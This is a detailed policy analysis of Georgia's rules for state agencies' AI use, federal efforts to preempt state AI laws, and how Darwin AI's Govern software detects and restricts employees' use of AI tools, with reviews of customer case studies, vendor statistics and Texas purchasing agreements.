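Georgia wrote these rules as an employer and a buyer of technology. Laws on how private companies build or sell AI are much more contentious, and the White House has been trying to discourage them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in May 2026 that Georgia's lawmakers "have had to tread lightly" as a result. Voters seemed more supportive of regulation. In the newspaper's poll, nearly 78% of likely Democratic primary voters wanted the federal government to write rules for AI, and 67% of Republican primary voters supported regulation.

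GTA's rules govern how state agencies buy and use AI, and GTA could issue them without a vote in the legislature. The legislature's two AI bills of 2026 concern the private sector. Senate Bill 540 deals with companion chatbots, and Senate Bill 444, which Kemp signed, deals with decisions on insurance coverage.

The federal pressure comes mainly from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, withhold part of those states' funding from a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider placing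 similar conditions on their grants.

In the order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt, or override, conflicting state AI laws. But he told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and "State government procurement and use of AI".

That exemption applies only to the draft law, not to the sections on lawsuits and grants, so Georgia has no written guarantee that the task force will not challenge its rules. A challenge still seems unlikely. One of Trump's grounds for suing states is that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but US courts generally give a state more freedom when it chooses what to buy than when it regulates other people's trade. GTA's rules require suppliers to document how they test their systems and reduce bias, but a company can avoid this work by not selling to the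 state.

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. The main federal attempts were the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC proposed in July that federal law could override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act in May, before any judge ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so no court had settled that dispute.

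States have kept passing AI laws in the meantime, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

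The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state procurement rules and state rules for organisations that deploy AI and people who use it, Broadband Breakfast reported. GTA's requirement that agencies report AI incidents within 48 hours would probably survive because it applies to agencies, not developers.

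In November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law that protects people more strongly than the federal one. If the bill has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

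## How Darwin Govern finds AI tools and applies rules

Many of GTA's rules depend on employees remembering them when they open a chatbot. Darwin Govern can apply some of those rules automatically, through software on employees' work computers. Almost all public information about how it works comes from Darwin AI's own product pages, which describe functions that any customer can turn on. Neither GTA nor Darwin AI has said which ones Georgia uses.

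### What runs on the laptop

Govern works through an agent, meaning a background program rather than an AI agent, on each endpoint, such as an employee's laptop. According to Darwin AI's *Darwin's Activity Log*, this program carries out every block, redaction and warning. Darwin AI says the rules apply on any network because the program enforces them on the device. A caseworker's laptop would therefore follow the same rules at home as in the office.

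The agent probably includes a browser extension or something similar, although Darwin doesn't specify this on its pages. Office network equipment can usually detect that a laptop has connected to ChatGPT, but encryption hides the prompt unless the agency decrypts the traffic. Otherwise, software needs access to the web page itself to read the prompt and the account's email address. CrowdStrike, a security company, uses a browser extension in a comparable product, and IT departments can install it on all their laptops with a management tool such as Microsoft Intune. An extension works only in browsers that have it, so GTA would need to ask Darwin which browsers the agent covers and whether staff could avoid it by installing another browser.

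An agency can run Govern in Monitor mode, which records activity, before moving to Govern mode, which enforces rules. Most organisations can start to see their AI use "within days", according to Darwin AI's *Govern Every AI Tool Across Your Agency*. Enforcement takes more preparation because someone has to write and test the rules, and Darwin describes the switch to Govern mode as the hardest step for many agencies. A few weeks in Monitor mode could also give GTA the baseline that Deshpande's measures of success lack.

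### Finding and classifying AI tools

Govern looks for AI tools in the browser, AI features inside other software and AI applications installed on the device. Darwin lists shadow AI, meaning tools the agency has not approved, as another category. It overlaps with the first three, which are based on where a tool runs. An unapproved chatbot in a browser, for example, is both a browser tool and shadow AI.

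Govern seems to rely heavily on network traffic to find AI tools. Darwin AI wrote in *Darwin's AI Tool Explorer* that a tool previously had to "generate detectable network traffic" before an agency could govern it, by which point someone had already used it. The Explorer lets administrators look up a tool in Darwin's registry and classify it in advance. For example, if an administrator hears that a team plans to try an AI note-taker, she can mark it as unauthorised, and Govern will block it from the first attempt.

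Each registry entry has an overall risk rating and separate scores for privacy, security, transparency and governance. It also gives the tool's country of origin and lists what Govern can see and enforce in it. Darwin does not explain how it calculates the scores in its description of the Explorer, so they can't replace GTA's own review. The size of the registry is also unclear. Darwin refers to "hundreds" of tools in that description, but Darwin AI's *Govern the AI You Use. Build the AI You Need* claims coverage of more than 1,000. The larger figure may include tools detected on customers' devices.

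Administrators can set different rules for authorised, unauthorised, sandboxed and shadow tools, according to Darwin AI's *Darwin's Sensitivity Labels Enforcement*. Sandboxed tools are those the security team is still evaluating. Darwin does not define the difference between "unauthorised" and "shadow" tools. Presumably, unauthorised tools are those the agency has rejected, and shadow tools are those Govern has found but nobody has yet assessed. Darwin AI's *AI Navigator* uses different categories, including a "marketplace" of applications that employees can request.

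How an agency categorizes a tool affects any count of unapproved AI. If one agency leaves a new tool in the shadow category and another rejects it immediately, their figures will differ even if their staff behave the same way.

### Rules and responses

Agencies can vary their rules by department, user, tool, risk level and type of data. They can approve users one at a time or import groups from Microsoft Entra, which manages staff accounts. Darwin AI's *Darwin's User-Level Access Controls* describes three settings: everyone may use authorised tools, only named users may use certain tools, or every tool has its own list of permitted users. An agency with a few ChatGPT Enterprise licences could use such a list to limit ChatGPT to licence holders.

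When a rule applies, Govern can respond in several ways:

| Response | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The employee carries on | Drafting a memo in ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Warn | A message appears before a risky action | Uploading a file to an approved tool |
| Redact | Govern removes the sensitive text | A prompt that contains a Social Security number |
| Redirect | A message points to an approved tool | Opening an unapproved chatbot |
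| Block | Govern stops the visit, prompt or upload | Using a personal account |
| Alert | Administrators receive a notice | Repeated attempts to enter PII |
| Access request | The employee can ask for permission | A team that needs a tool the agency has blocked |

Agencies can combine these responses, for example by blocking an upload and alerting the security team. They can also rewrite the messages employees see. Darwin AI's *Darwin's Customizable End-User Messages* lists six types of pop-up, each with the agency's logo and room for a link to its AI policy or a request form. Explaining the block helps because employees who don't know why they were blocked may assume that ChatGPT is broken and call the help desk.

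Alerts go to a dashboard, where staff can assign each one to a colleague, track its status or mark it as a false positive. The dashboard also suggests up to six actions, which an administrator can carry out with one click, according to Darwin AI's *AI Risk Center*. If PII alerts rise suddenly, for instance, it suggests starting to block. That may be the wrong response if the rise comes from a badly written rule that flags invoice numbers as Social Security numbers, so someone should read a sample of the alerts first.

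All these settings apply to tools, people and data, while GTA's traffic-light table applies to uses. Govern can stop a department from opening ChatGPT, but Darwin does not describe a rule that would let an employee use it to summarise a benefits policy but not to decide a claim. The dashboard groups alerts by "use case", so the software apparently tries to identify what people are doing.

### One benefits case, step by step

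Suppose a caseworker with a state laptop wants to use ChatGPT to summarise a benefits case. Her agency has classed ChatGPT as authorised and set Govern to block PII. The agency has also registered its email domain and the name of the state's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace. These settings are hypothetical, but Darwin documents each function they use.

When she opens ChatGPT, Govern identifies the tool and checks that she is on the list of permitted users. She is, but she is still signed in with her personal Gmail address. Govern blocks the session because the address doesn't match the agency's domain. Darwin AI calls this Shadow Account Enforcement. Govern then shows a pop-up with instructions to use her state account.

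She signs in with her state email address, but ChatGPT opens a personal workspace that she created with that address last year. Anything she enters there falls outside the state's agreement with OpenAI, and the state's ChatGPT administrators would have no record of it. Govern checks the account and the workspace separately, so it now accepts her account but blocks her again until she switches to the state's workspace.

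This check could be stricter than SS-25-001, which may permit a free ChatGPT account opened with a state email address. GTA would have to decide whether the software should enforce more than the standard requires.

The caseworker pastes the case into the right workspace. Govern looks for sensitive data with regular expressions (regexes), which describe text patterns. A simple regex for a Social Security number matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits. Darwin AI's *Custom Data Protection* explains that other conditions then help determine whether the match is real. If "SSN" appears nearby, for example, the match is more likely to be a Social Security number. The match counts as a violation once the confidence reaches a threshold. Govern ignores values on an allow list, which contains data the agency knows is safe, such as its own phone numbers.

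An administrator can add regexes for the agency's own identifiers, such as case numbers made up of two letters and eight digits. But a case file may also describe a widow with twins who lost her job when the town's only sawmill closed. Govern could redact her Social Security number and case number but let that description through, because it contains no number for a regex to match, and her neighbours could identify her from it.

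In this example Govern blocks the prompt, so the caseworker tries to upload the case as a PDF. The software scans the contents of PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets, text files and Markdown files for PII, according to Darwin AI's *Darwin's File Upload Controls*. Darwin AI does not list photographs or explain whether the software can read scanned pages, though residents may send a benefits office handwritten forms or pictures of their documents.

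Govern can also read labels such as "Confidential" that staff attach to files with Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software. The agency can block all uploads, block files with certain labels, or allow only files with approved labels, which also blocks unlabelled files. But if the caseworker copies text from a confidential file into the prompt box, the label isn't copied with it, so Govern has to rely on its text patterns.

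Govern finds the Social Security number in the PDF, blocks the upload and raises an alert. The caseworker can request an exception. Darwin AI's *Darwin's Notification Center* describes how the software can email such requests to a shared inbox. For PII, that inbox would need to belong to GTA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, because SS-25-001 requires that office's approval. If the request went to the caseworker's own IT department instead, an administrator could approve an override that the department has no authority to grant.

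If the office approves the request, ChatGPT can write the summary. Govern can check the response for sensitive data too, but it can't detect whether the summary leaves out the resident's disability.

### What Govern records

The blocked upload creates an entry in the Activity Log with the tool, its web domain, the laptop, the user, the time and the action. The entry also lists the rule that applied, the reason for the match and a link to any alert. If Govern both blocks and warns, it records two entries. Administrators can search these entries and export them as a spreadsheet. A separate Audit Log records logins and changes to the rules, so an investigator could check whether someone had weakened a rule before an incident.

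Darwin suggests that if a tool stops working and the Activity Log has no matching entry, Govern was not the cause. That is reasonable if the agent is running properly. But an agent that has crashed or lost its connection might also leave no entry, so GTA would need a separate list of the laptops that are reporting normally.

Govern also keeps records of AI sessions, including the signed-in email address and the workspace. Darwin promises "a complete record of AI activity", but its product pages don't specify whether this includes the full text of every permitted prompt and response. GTA's standard requires agencies to keep both, along with a record of the human review, so metadata such as the time, tool and user would not be enough. On its page about Lake Stevens, Washington, Darwin promises "metadata and audit trails", which is equally vague.

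When Govern raises an alert about a file, it stores the PII it found and some of the surrounding text. Investigators can therefore understand the alert without opening the original file, which Darwin presents as a way to limit exposure. But Govern then holds a copy of some of the information it is supposed to protect, so GTA would need to know how long Govern keeps these excerpts and who can read them.

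### Tools and devices outside its reach

Govern covers some AI tools more fully than others. The table shows the tools that Darwin lists for each check:

| Tool | Signed-in account | Workspace | PII in uploaded files | Purview label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
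| Microsoft 365 Copilot Cloud | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Grammarly, Perplexity AI, Grok and Qwen | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Account checks therefore cover nine tools and workspace checks cover three. Darwin may add more, but the gap for Gemini matters now because Georgia's innovation lab has been testing Gemini Enterprise. Govern can still block tools outside the table entirely, as long as it recognises them. But an agency that permitted a specialised transcription tool would have less control over how staff use it than it has with ChatGPT.

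The account and workspace checks also require a managed device. If the caseworker photographs the case with her personal phone and uploads the picture to ChatGPT over a mobile connection, she bypasses both the agent and the state's network, and Govern's records would show no violation. Strict blocking on laptops could make this more common, and Darwin itself warns that a simple on/off switch "pushes employees toward shadow AI". A useful approved tool would probably do more to prevent this than another laptop rule. Agencies could also ask staff about phone use in an anonymous survey.

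The agent on an employee's laptop can't observe what happens on a supplier's servers, including any use of AI there. Suppose a clerk clicks the new summary button in the permitting system. Her browser sends the request to the permitting supplier, whose server passes the application to an AI model run by another company. The agent can detect that she used the permitting system and might recognise the button, but it can't detect the transfer between the two companies.

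Carahsoft says Govern gives agencies visibility into "embedded vendor AI features". Darwin doesn't explain how it detects them, but it could match software on the agency's devices with a registry of products that have AI features. This would work better for well-known products than for software from a small permitting supplier that adds an AI feature overnight. It also would not reveal which AI company receives the data.

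Some embedded AI doesn't involve an employee's device. A benefits system might score claims for fraud every night on the supplier's servers, without anyone opening an AI tool. The agency would learn about that from the contract, from the supplier's notices or by asking. Govern might detect an employee using a website to build a travel-planning agent, but the finished agent could run in the cloud while her laptop is closed. The account, workspace and upload checks cover people's own sessions with AI tools, so they would give Thomas only part of the daily view of agents that she wants.

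### Which state rules software can enforce

Govern could help agencies with many of the duties in SS-25-001, but none of them becomes fully automatic:

| Duty in SS-25-001 | What Govern can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use state credentials | Check the signed-in email address in nine tools | Approve exceptions |
| Keep PII and regulated data out without approval | Scan prompts and certain files, then redact or block | Decide on approvals and recognise details that fit no pattern |
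| Keep an AI inventory | List the tools it detects | Add each tool's purpose, planned tools and AI on suppliers' servers |
| Keep records of prompts, responses and reviews | Log sessions and enforcement actions | Make sure the full text and the review are in the record |
| Report significant incidents within 48 hours | Raise an immediate alert | Decide whether the incident is significant and report it |
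| Get approval before buying generative AI | Block a tool that the agency has not approved | Review the product and negotiate the contract |
| Have qualified staff review outputs | Restrict a tool to trained staff | Compare the output with the source material |
| Label AI-assisted work | Link to the labelling rules in a pop-up | Add an honest label |
| Audit systems every year for accuracy, bias and security weaknesses | Show which tools staff use most | Design the tests, run them and interpret the results |
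| Keep AI out of eligibility decisions | Restrict access by department | Check how staff actually reach decisions |

Govern could add a tool to the inventory when it first detects the tool, without waiting for the agency's annual report. But the standard also covers planned tools, which produce no traffic for Govern to detect. GTA would get a better inventory by combining Govern's list with purchasing records and agency reports than by replacing the agency reports with Govern's list.

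The labelling rule is much harder to automate. If an employee asks ChatGPT for three ideas and then writes her own memo, Govern may have a record of the session, but it can't determine how much of the memo came from the chatbot. An agency could compare a sample of finished documents with the logs, but a person would still have to judge each one.

Bias audits involve data that Govern doesn't normally collect. To test whether a chatbot gives worse answers to residents who write in Spanish, an agency would need matched questions in English and Spanish and someone qualified to compare the answers. Darwin AI's own *A CISO's approach to solving AI governance* (2026), a briefing written with former Texas chief information security officer Nancy Rainosek, recommends human oversight "where the stakes demand it".

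### One state, many agencies

In July 2026 Darwin AI announced a "multi-tenant" design for Darwin Enterprise. A tenant is a customer or unit with a separate area in a shared software system, so each Georgia agency could be a tenant under GTA's oversight.

The design suits GTA's legal position because GTA's standards set a minimum and agencies have different needs. A public health department might block all file uploads to chatbots, while a tourism office might allow most. An office that doesn't have to follow GTA's rules, such as the secretary of state's, could also join as a tenant and keep control of its own rules.

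Darwin did not explain what happens when a central rule and an agency's rule conflict. Suppose GTA sets Govern to block Social Security numbers in every chatbot, but an agency prefers to show a warning. If the agency can change the setting, GTA's rule is only a default. If it can't, GTA needs a quick way to approve exceptions, for example when an agency has permission to use PII in a particular system. Before GTA adds agencies to the system, it should decide which settings they can change.

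Shared oversight also requires agencies to agree on what counts as unauthorised use. If one agency authorises Grammarly and another prohibits it, a statewide count of unauthorised sessions would include Grammarly sessions only from the second agency. GTA could still count all Grammarly sessions, but it would need a common method to compare the agencies' compliance.

Customers can run Darwin Enterprise in their own cloud or in an environment with TX-RAMP Level 2 certification, a Texas security standard. Georgia uses a different programme, GovRAMP, as the basis for requirements that new state contracts including cloud services have had to meet since 1 October 2026, according to GL Solutions' *Georgia Adopts GovRAMP for State Cloud Security*. Carahsoft lists Darwin's GovRAMP certification as "in progress". GTA has not published the date of any contract with Darwin. A contract signed in June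 might not be subject to the requirements, but one signed on or after 1 October would be.

### Comparison with general security software

State agencies typically already have security software, so GTA could have tried to extend that instead. Dustin Haisler, Darwin's chief AI officer, argues that Govern works alongside such software, gives "more robust insight and control" over AI, and has features for government records and compliance. Darwin says that traditional data loss prevention (DLP) tools "were not designed for AI usage", whereas Govern checks both prompts and responses.

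That argument is weaker than it was when DLP products mainly watched email, USB drives and file sharing, because several now cover chatbots too. Safetica's *Data policies* describes controls on files, pasted text and typed prompts in ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. An organisation can allow this input, log it, notify the user or block it, which closely resembles Govern's responses.

CrowdStrike's product also applies rules to AI use in the browser. Administrators can report, allow or block a request and write their own block messages, according to CrowdStrike's *Access Rules*. The software can run detectors on the content users exchange with an AI system, and it keeps the equivalent of an audit log for changes to the rules. CrowdStrike's *Secure Shadow AI at the Control Plane with Falcon for IT* describes a dashboard of AI tools, models and browser or coding extensions on an organisation's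 devices. The dashboard also includes the frameworks developers use to build AI agents, which is close to what Thomas wanted to see. Darwin's claim in its briefing with Rainosek is therefore too sweeping when it says that personal accounts, free tools and embedded features don't appear on security dashboards.

Darwin also overstates its case against relying on Purview alone. Purview has its own controls for AI websites, although Darwin says that a Purview label "stops mattering" when an employee drags a file into ChatGPT. In *DLP Policy*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, Bosanac89 (2026) described a rule that should have blocked people from pasting Social Security and credit card numbers into chatbots or uploading them, but it still did not work after several hours of troubleshooting. This was one user with a test machine, so the post is little evidence of Purview's reliability, but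 it shows that an agency can own a control without having it working. Microsoft also requires organisations to enrol their devices and install an extension before the controls work in Chrome.

General products may have an advantage in detecting sensitive data. Palo Alto Networks' *Enterprise DLP* warns that regexes are "prone to false positive detections" and describes adding machine learning and large language models to reduce them. Darwin's documentation describes regexes with keywords, thresholds and allow lists. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither shows which makes fewer mistakes on a benefits case.

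The stronger argument for Govern is that it saves work. It combines the tool registry, account checks, access requests and logs in one product for government, so an agency has less to assemble itself. Before he used Govern, Chris McMasters, the chief information officer of Corona, California, had plenty of data about the software on the city's network but lacked "people who have time to look at that", he said in Government Technology's *How Corona Tackled AI's Visibility Problem*. A Georgia agency with the same problem might benefit from Govern even if its existing software could do much of the job.

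How much an agency gains from Govern depends on what security software it already has and how well that software is set up. An agency with a working Purview rule for chatbots would gain less than one without data loss prevention (DLP) software, and it would have to maintain two sets of rules. Darwin says customers will "soon" be able to import their Purview patterns, which would reduce the duplication. GTA could measure what Govern adds by running it in Monitor mode on laptops that already have other security software, then comparing the AI tools and sensitive prompts each product finds.

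## What other governments using the software report

Two of Darwin's customers, the city of Corona, California, and CapMetro, the public transit agency for the Austin, Texas, area, have publicly described how they use Govern. Both are pleased with it, mainly because they can now see which AI tools their staff use. Neither account includes figures from before and after installation, so the accounts are better evidence that a public body can run the software than that the software reduces risk.

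### Corona, California

The information about Corona's experience comes from an article by an editor at Government Technology. The article is not sponsored, but the magazine has ties to Darwin, and the only people quoted are Maital and Chris McMasters, the city's chief information officer.

McMasters told Government Technology that early discussions of AI focused on writing a "perfect set of policies" before anyone could use it. Unlike Georgia, which wrote its rules first, he set out to learn which employees used AI at work, how often, and whether they feared for their jobs. Most were curious about AI. He concluded that they would keep using it with or without a policy, so the city should find a safe way to let them.

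McMasters wanted protection that employees would not have to think about much. Govern probably also saves work for his short-staffed team, but he did not estimate how many hours it saves or how many hours his team now spends on its alerts. Georgia's agencies would need both numbers to plan their staffing.

Most importantly, McMasters's team can now see when employees share sensitive data in breach of the city's policy, and it takes corrective action to prevent a repeat. As the article describes it, this happens after the data has been shared, so the benefit differs from blocking a prompt before it leaves the laptop. McMasters did not describe the data, the number of cases or the corrective action, which could be anything from a reminder to a new blocking rule. A count of employees who repeated the mistake after a correction would show whether the approach works.

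Corona also uses Govern to manage its spending on AI licences. McMasters can see which departments use AI most and which tools they prefer, and he worked with Darwin's team on the cost calculations. If a department pays for 50 licences and only 12 people use them, the city can cancel or reassign the rest. Georgia could do the same with its 500 ChatGPT Enterprise licences. Usage is only a rough guide to value, though, because an employee who translates an emergency notice once a month may need a licence more than a colleague who rewords emails every day.

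Maital said that cities like Corona get a similar impact to some bigger cities, "if not better", on budgets they can afford. Nobody can check that comparison from the article, which has no figures for Corona's staff, laptops, AI tools or savings, and no price or installation date.

### CapMetro

CapMetro's experience is closer to Georgia's, because the agency wrote an AI policy before it expanded its use of AI. The source is weaker, because Darwin AI's *How CapMetro Gained Visibility into AI Usage* is a vendor's case study, published on the company's website and as sponsored content on Government Technology's. It quotes three CapMetro employees by name, from cybersecurity, data governance and digital transformation, so the agency evidently agreed to be associated with it.

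The agency became concerned when it realised how many of its existing tools had gained AI features. Its leaders asked managers how their teams were using AI and could not get a clear answer. Frank Trevino, the cybersecurity manager, said the main worry at first was which AI tools were in use and how people were using them.

Govern found that CapMetro staff were using AI in many more areas than the agency had thought, according to Stephan Schindehette, who leads data governance there: "We didn't think there were very many, and we found out there were dozens." "Dozens" is the only number in the case study, and it's unclear what it counts, since "areas" could mean tools, teams or types of work. Some may also have been approved products with new AI features, which would not be shadow AI.

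The finding is still useful, because managers could not describe their teams' AI use when asked, and software on the agency's devices detected more of it. Georgia's inventory could miss tools for the same reason, since it depends on agencies reporting their own tools to GTA. A one-off survey of employees, or the security software CapMetro already had, might have found many of the same tools as Govern, but the case study does not compare Govern with either.

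The case study is less clear about what CapMetro did with the information. Trevino said the agency now looks for trends in AI use and focuses its efforts on them. Jessica Delgado, a programme manager, said staff can see in real time which departments use AI and where the agency might be at risk. Neither gave an example of a tool the agency blocked, a rule it changed or a leak it stopped. CapMetro may well have done all three, but the case study shows only that staff know more about the agency's AI use than they did before.

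### The customers nobody has quoted

Corona and CapMetro show that ordinary public bodies can install Govern and get information their managers value, which matters because the company is young and has a small staff. But each is a single employer, and neither account covers coordinating dozens of agencies with their own IT departments, as GTA would have to do.

These accounts also can't show how typical the results are. A company chooses satisfied customers for its case studies, and a city that dropped the software has little reason to talk to a magazine about it. Darwin AI also names the city of Fishers, Indiana, and the Central Ohio Transit Authority as customers in a press release, but does not describe their results. None of these accounts quotes a former customer or describes a failed installation, a cancelled contract or a city council dispute. Such problems may still have occurred,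 since promotional material would leave them out.

Council agendas, budget papers and renewal decisions are better places to look. A renewal would be a fairly strong sign of satisfaction if the customer had paid full price for the first year and compared alternatives before signing again. GTA could also ask Darwin for a list of all its customers, including those that left, and choose which ones to call. It could ask each one how many laptops run the software, how many alerts are false, and what employees complain about.

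It is also hard to tell whether Govern caused a reported improvement. Suppose a city installs Govern, trains its staff and buys ChatGPT Enterprise in the same three months, and employees then enter fewer Social Security numbers into personal chatbot accounts. Any of the three could explain the change. The city could learn more by giving all departments the training and licences at the same time, installing Govern in some departments a few months before the others, and comparing the two groups.

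### Darwin's headline figures

Darwin publishes several figures that appear to combine results from its customers. The boldest claim, on its product page for Govern, is that "shadow AI usage" fell from more than 60% before deployment to 0% afterwards. The page does not give the number of agencies, the dates, the period between the two measurements or a definition of shadow AI.

The company has also reported that over 40% of public sector employees use AI tools on unapproved platforms, according to Cities Today's *Darwin emerges to help cities govern AI*. This is a share of employees, while the 60% is a share of use, so both could be true. For example, in an office of 100 people, 40 might use unapproved tools and account for 600 of the office's 1,000 weekly AI sessions. If the five heaviest users of unapproved tools switched to an approved one, the share of use could fall sharply while the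 share of employees fell only to 35%.

The 60% figure may come from the free shadow AI assessments that Darwin offers qualifying agencies before they commit any money. An assessment could help an agency even if the combined figure is not typical, as long as the agency gets the full list of tools and applies its own definition of "unapproved".

The 0% is harder to accept as a measure of what employees do. An agency can reach zero on its own devices by approving some tools and blocking the rest. Take the same 1,000 weekly sessions, 600 of them in unapproved tools. The agency reviews those tools and approves the ones behind 200 sessions. It blocks the others, which account for 400. Employees move 300 of the blocked sessions to an approved chatbot and the remaining 100 to their personal phones:

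| Weekly AI sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools on managed laptops | 400 | 900 |
| Unapproved tools on managed laptops | 600 | 0 |
| Unapproved tools on personal phones | 0 | 100 |
| Unapproved share on laptops | 60% | 0% |
| Unapproved share overall | 60% | 10% |

In this example, the agency's unapproved use fell by five sixths, but Govern would report that it had ended. The 100 sessions on phones may also matter most, because an employee who switches devices may be working with material that the laptop would have blocked.

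Even on managed laptops, the 0% claim would be accurate only if Govern recognised every AI tool. On the page that carries this claim, Darwin also warns that new AI tools appear every day, and Govern might not count a tool that is not yet in its registry.

A count of zero could also result if Darwin counts only sessions that employees completed, which would leave out blocked attempts, or if it stops counting a tool as shadow AI once an administrator has classified it. In a notice about the Activity Log, Darwin was more cautious about what its customers can demonstrate. It wrote that setting up a policy is the easy part, and that proving it works on every endpoint "is where most agencies get stuck".

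To test a claim of 0%, GTA could publish the number of blocked attempts alongside completed sessions, report how many state laptops run Govern, and survey employees anonymously about using AI on their phones. If blocked attempts fell, use of the approved chatbot rose and few employees reported using AI on their phones, GTA would have good reason to think that behaviour had changed.

On its home page, Darwin AI also reports more than 5,000 policy violations prevented "across multiple departments" and more than one million redactions of personally identifiable information. It gives no time period for either total and no number of customers or employees.

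The two totals don't obviously fit together, and Darwin does not explain the difference. If each redaction prevented one violation, Darwin would have prevented at least a million violations, not 5,000. Darwin may count each piece of text it removes as a redaction but treat a whole prompt or file as one violation. A spreadsheet with 200 Social Security numbers would then count as 200 redactions and one violation. Alternatively, the violations may come from a single customer with several departments, and the redactions from all of Darwin's customers.

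Readers also can't tell whether 5,000 violations is a lot without knowing how many employees and how long a period the figure covers. Among 10,000 employees over a year, it would average one violation per person every two years. Among 500 employees over a month, it would average ten each, which would suggest a serious problem or a badly written rule. One employee trying to paste the same letter five times might count as five violations, and a false match might count as a redaction.

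The million redactions still deserve some weight. Even if only one in a hundred stopped real personal data from reaching an unsuitable account, Govern prevented 10,000 such disclosures. Darwin could make the claim much stronger by having people check a random sample of redactions and by reporting the number of redactions per 1,000 prompts.

### Texas and the purchasing agreements

Public records in Texas cover how governments can buy Darwin's software and at what price, but they contain no results from using it.

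One way for agencies to buy the software is through TXShare, a cooperative purchasing programme run by the North Central Texas Council of Governments. On 3 June 2026, two days before the Georgia announcement, Darwin AI (2026) said that TXShare had awarded it a contract and that agencies could order through an online service called Civic Marketplace.

Official records confirm part of this. TXShare's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Compliance, and Enablement Platform* lists a request for proposals, a public advertisement and a board approval for this type of software. That page is for another supplier, Tekgration. Carahsoft's *Texas Share Contract* shows that Carahsoft holds a contract in the same category from 17 April 2026 to 30 April 2028. TXShare therefore invited proposals and chose at least two suppliers. The evidence for Darwin's own award is Darwin's announcement. Because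 TXShare chose more than one supplier, the award would not show that it considered Govern better than its competitors.

The other route is a bulk purchase agreement with the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's counterpart to GTA. In a sponsored article in Government Technology, Darwin identifies the agreement as BP2026-0015, with Carahsoft as the contractor, and says it is one of only four technology providers with an active agreement of this kind. Darwin also lists DIR among the Texas agencies it "works with", which could refer just to the purchase agreement. If DIR also runs Govern on its own laptops, its decision to negotiate a statewide price would be a modest endorsement.

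State law confirms the main advantage that Darwin advertises. Under the Texas Government Code's *Purchase of Information Technology Commodity Items*, a state agency that buys software from DIR's list can choose a supplier directly for contracts of up to $50,000. Above that, it must request prices from at least three suppliers, and above $1 million from at least six, or from all of them if the category has fewer. It cannot use the list for contracts over $10 million. These rules do not apply to DIR bulk purchases. The handbook of the state's Department of Family and Protective Services, Texas DFPS (2025), likewise states that bulk purchases need no competition and have no dollar threshold.

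A Texas agency could therefore spend $2 million on Govern without asking any other supplier for a price. This could save months, but the agency would lose a chance to find out whether its existing security software could do the same job for less.

An older agreement shows what such a document usually contains. Texas DIR's *Bulk Purchase Agreement, FY 2022-2023 Hardware and Peripherals* (2022), signed with the reseller SHI, gave customers an extra discount on top of an existing contract. It required no minimum order, and every customer paid the same unit price whether it bought one laptop or a thousand. SHI had to report all its sales to DIR. The agreement set no performance standards for the products. Darwin's agreement may differ, but the sponsored article also describes a negotiated discount that does not depend on the size of the order.

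The article gives no prices. Carahsoft's *Appendix C*, a price index for one of its software contracts with DIR, lists Darwin AI at 2% below list price. Many other products on the index have the same discount, while one security product is 35% off. It is not clear whether the bulk agreement is based on this contract, and a bulk agreement would normally offer a larger discount.

When DIR chooses a supplier because of a percentage discount, Texas law requires it to explain in writing how the arrangement gives Texas the best value. GTA could ask for that explanation and use the Texas price in its own negotiations. If Georgia bought through the Texas agreement instead, DIR could charge it an administrative fee.

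Figures on actual purchases may take longer. In a report on its bulk purchases, Texas DIR (2022) said it would wait until 2024 to report purchases under a cloud agreement that began in fiscal year 2022. If Carahsoft has to report its sales as SHI did, DIR should eventually know which public bodies bought Govern and which bought it again. It would be worth GTA's time to call any that bought it only once.

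## What inventories and surveys show about untracked AI in government

CapMetro's managers could not describe their teams' AI use until monitoring software gave them a list. That example comes from a vendor, but auditors with no commercial interest have found similar gaps in the US federal government, where agencies have had to list their AI since a presidential order in December 2020. The audits support the premise of the Georgia deal and also show that some of the AI that agencies miss runs inside contractors' services.

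### Audits of federal AI inventories

Federal inventories list "use cases", which are particular jobs an agency gives to AI, such as choosing tax returns to audit. In its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were already in operation, and the other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave full information for every entry. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

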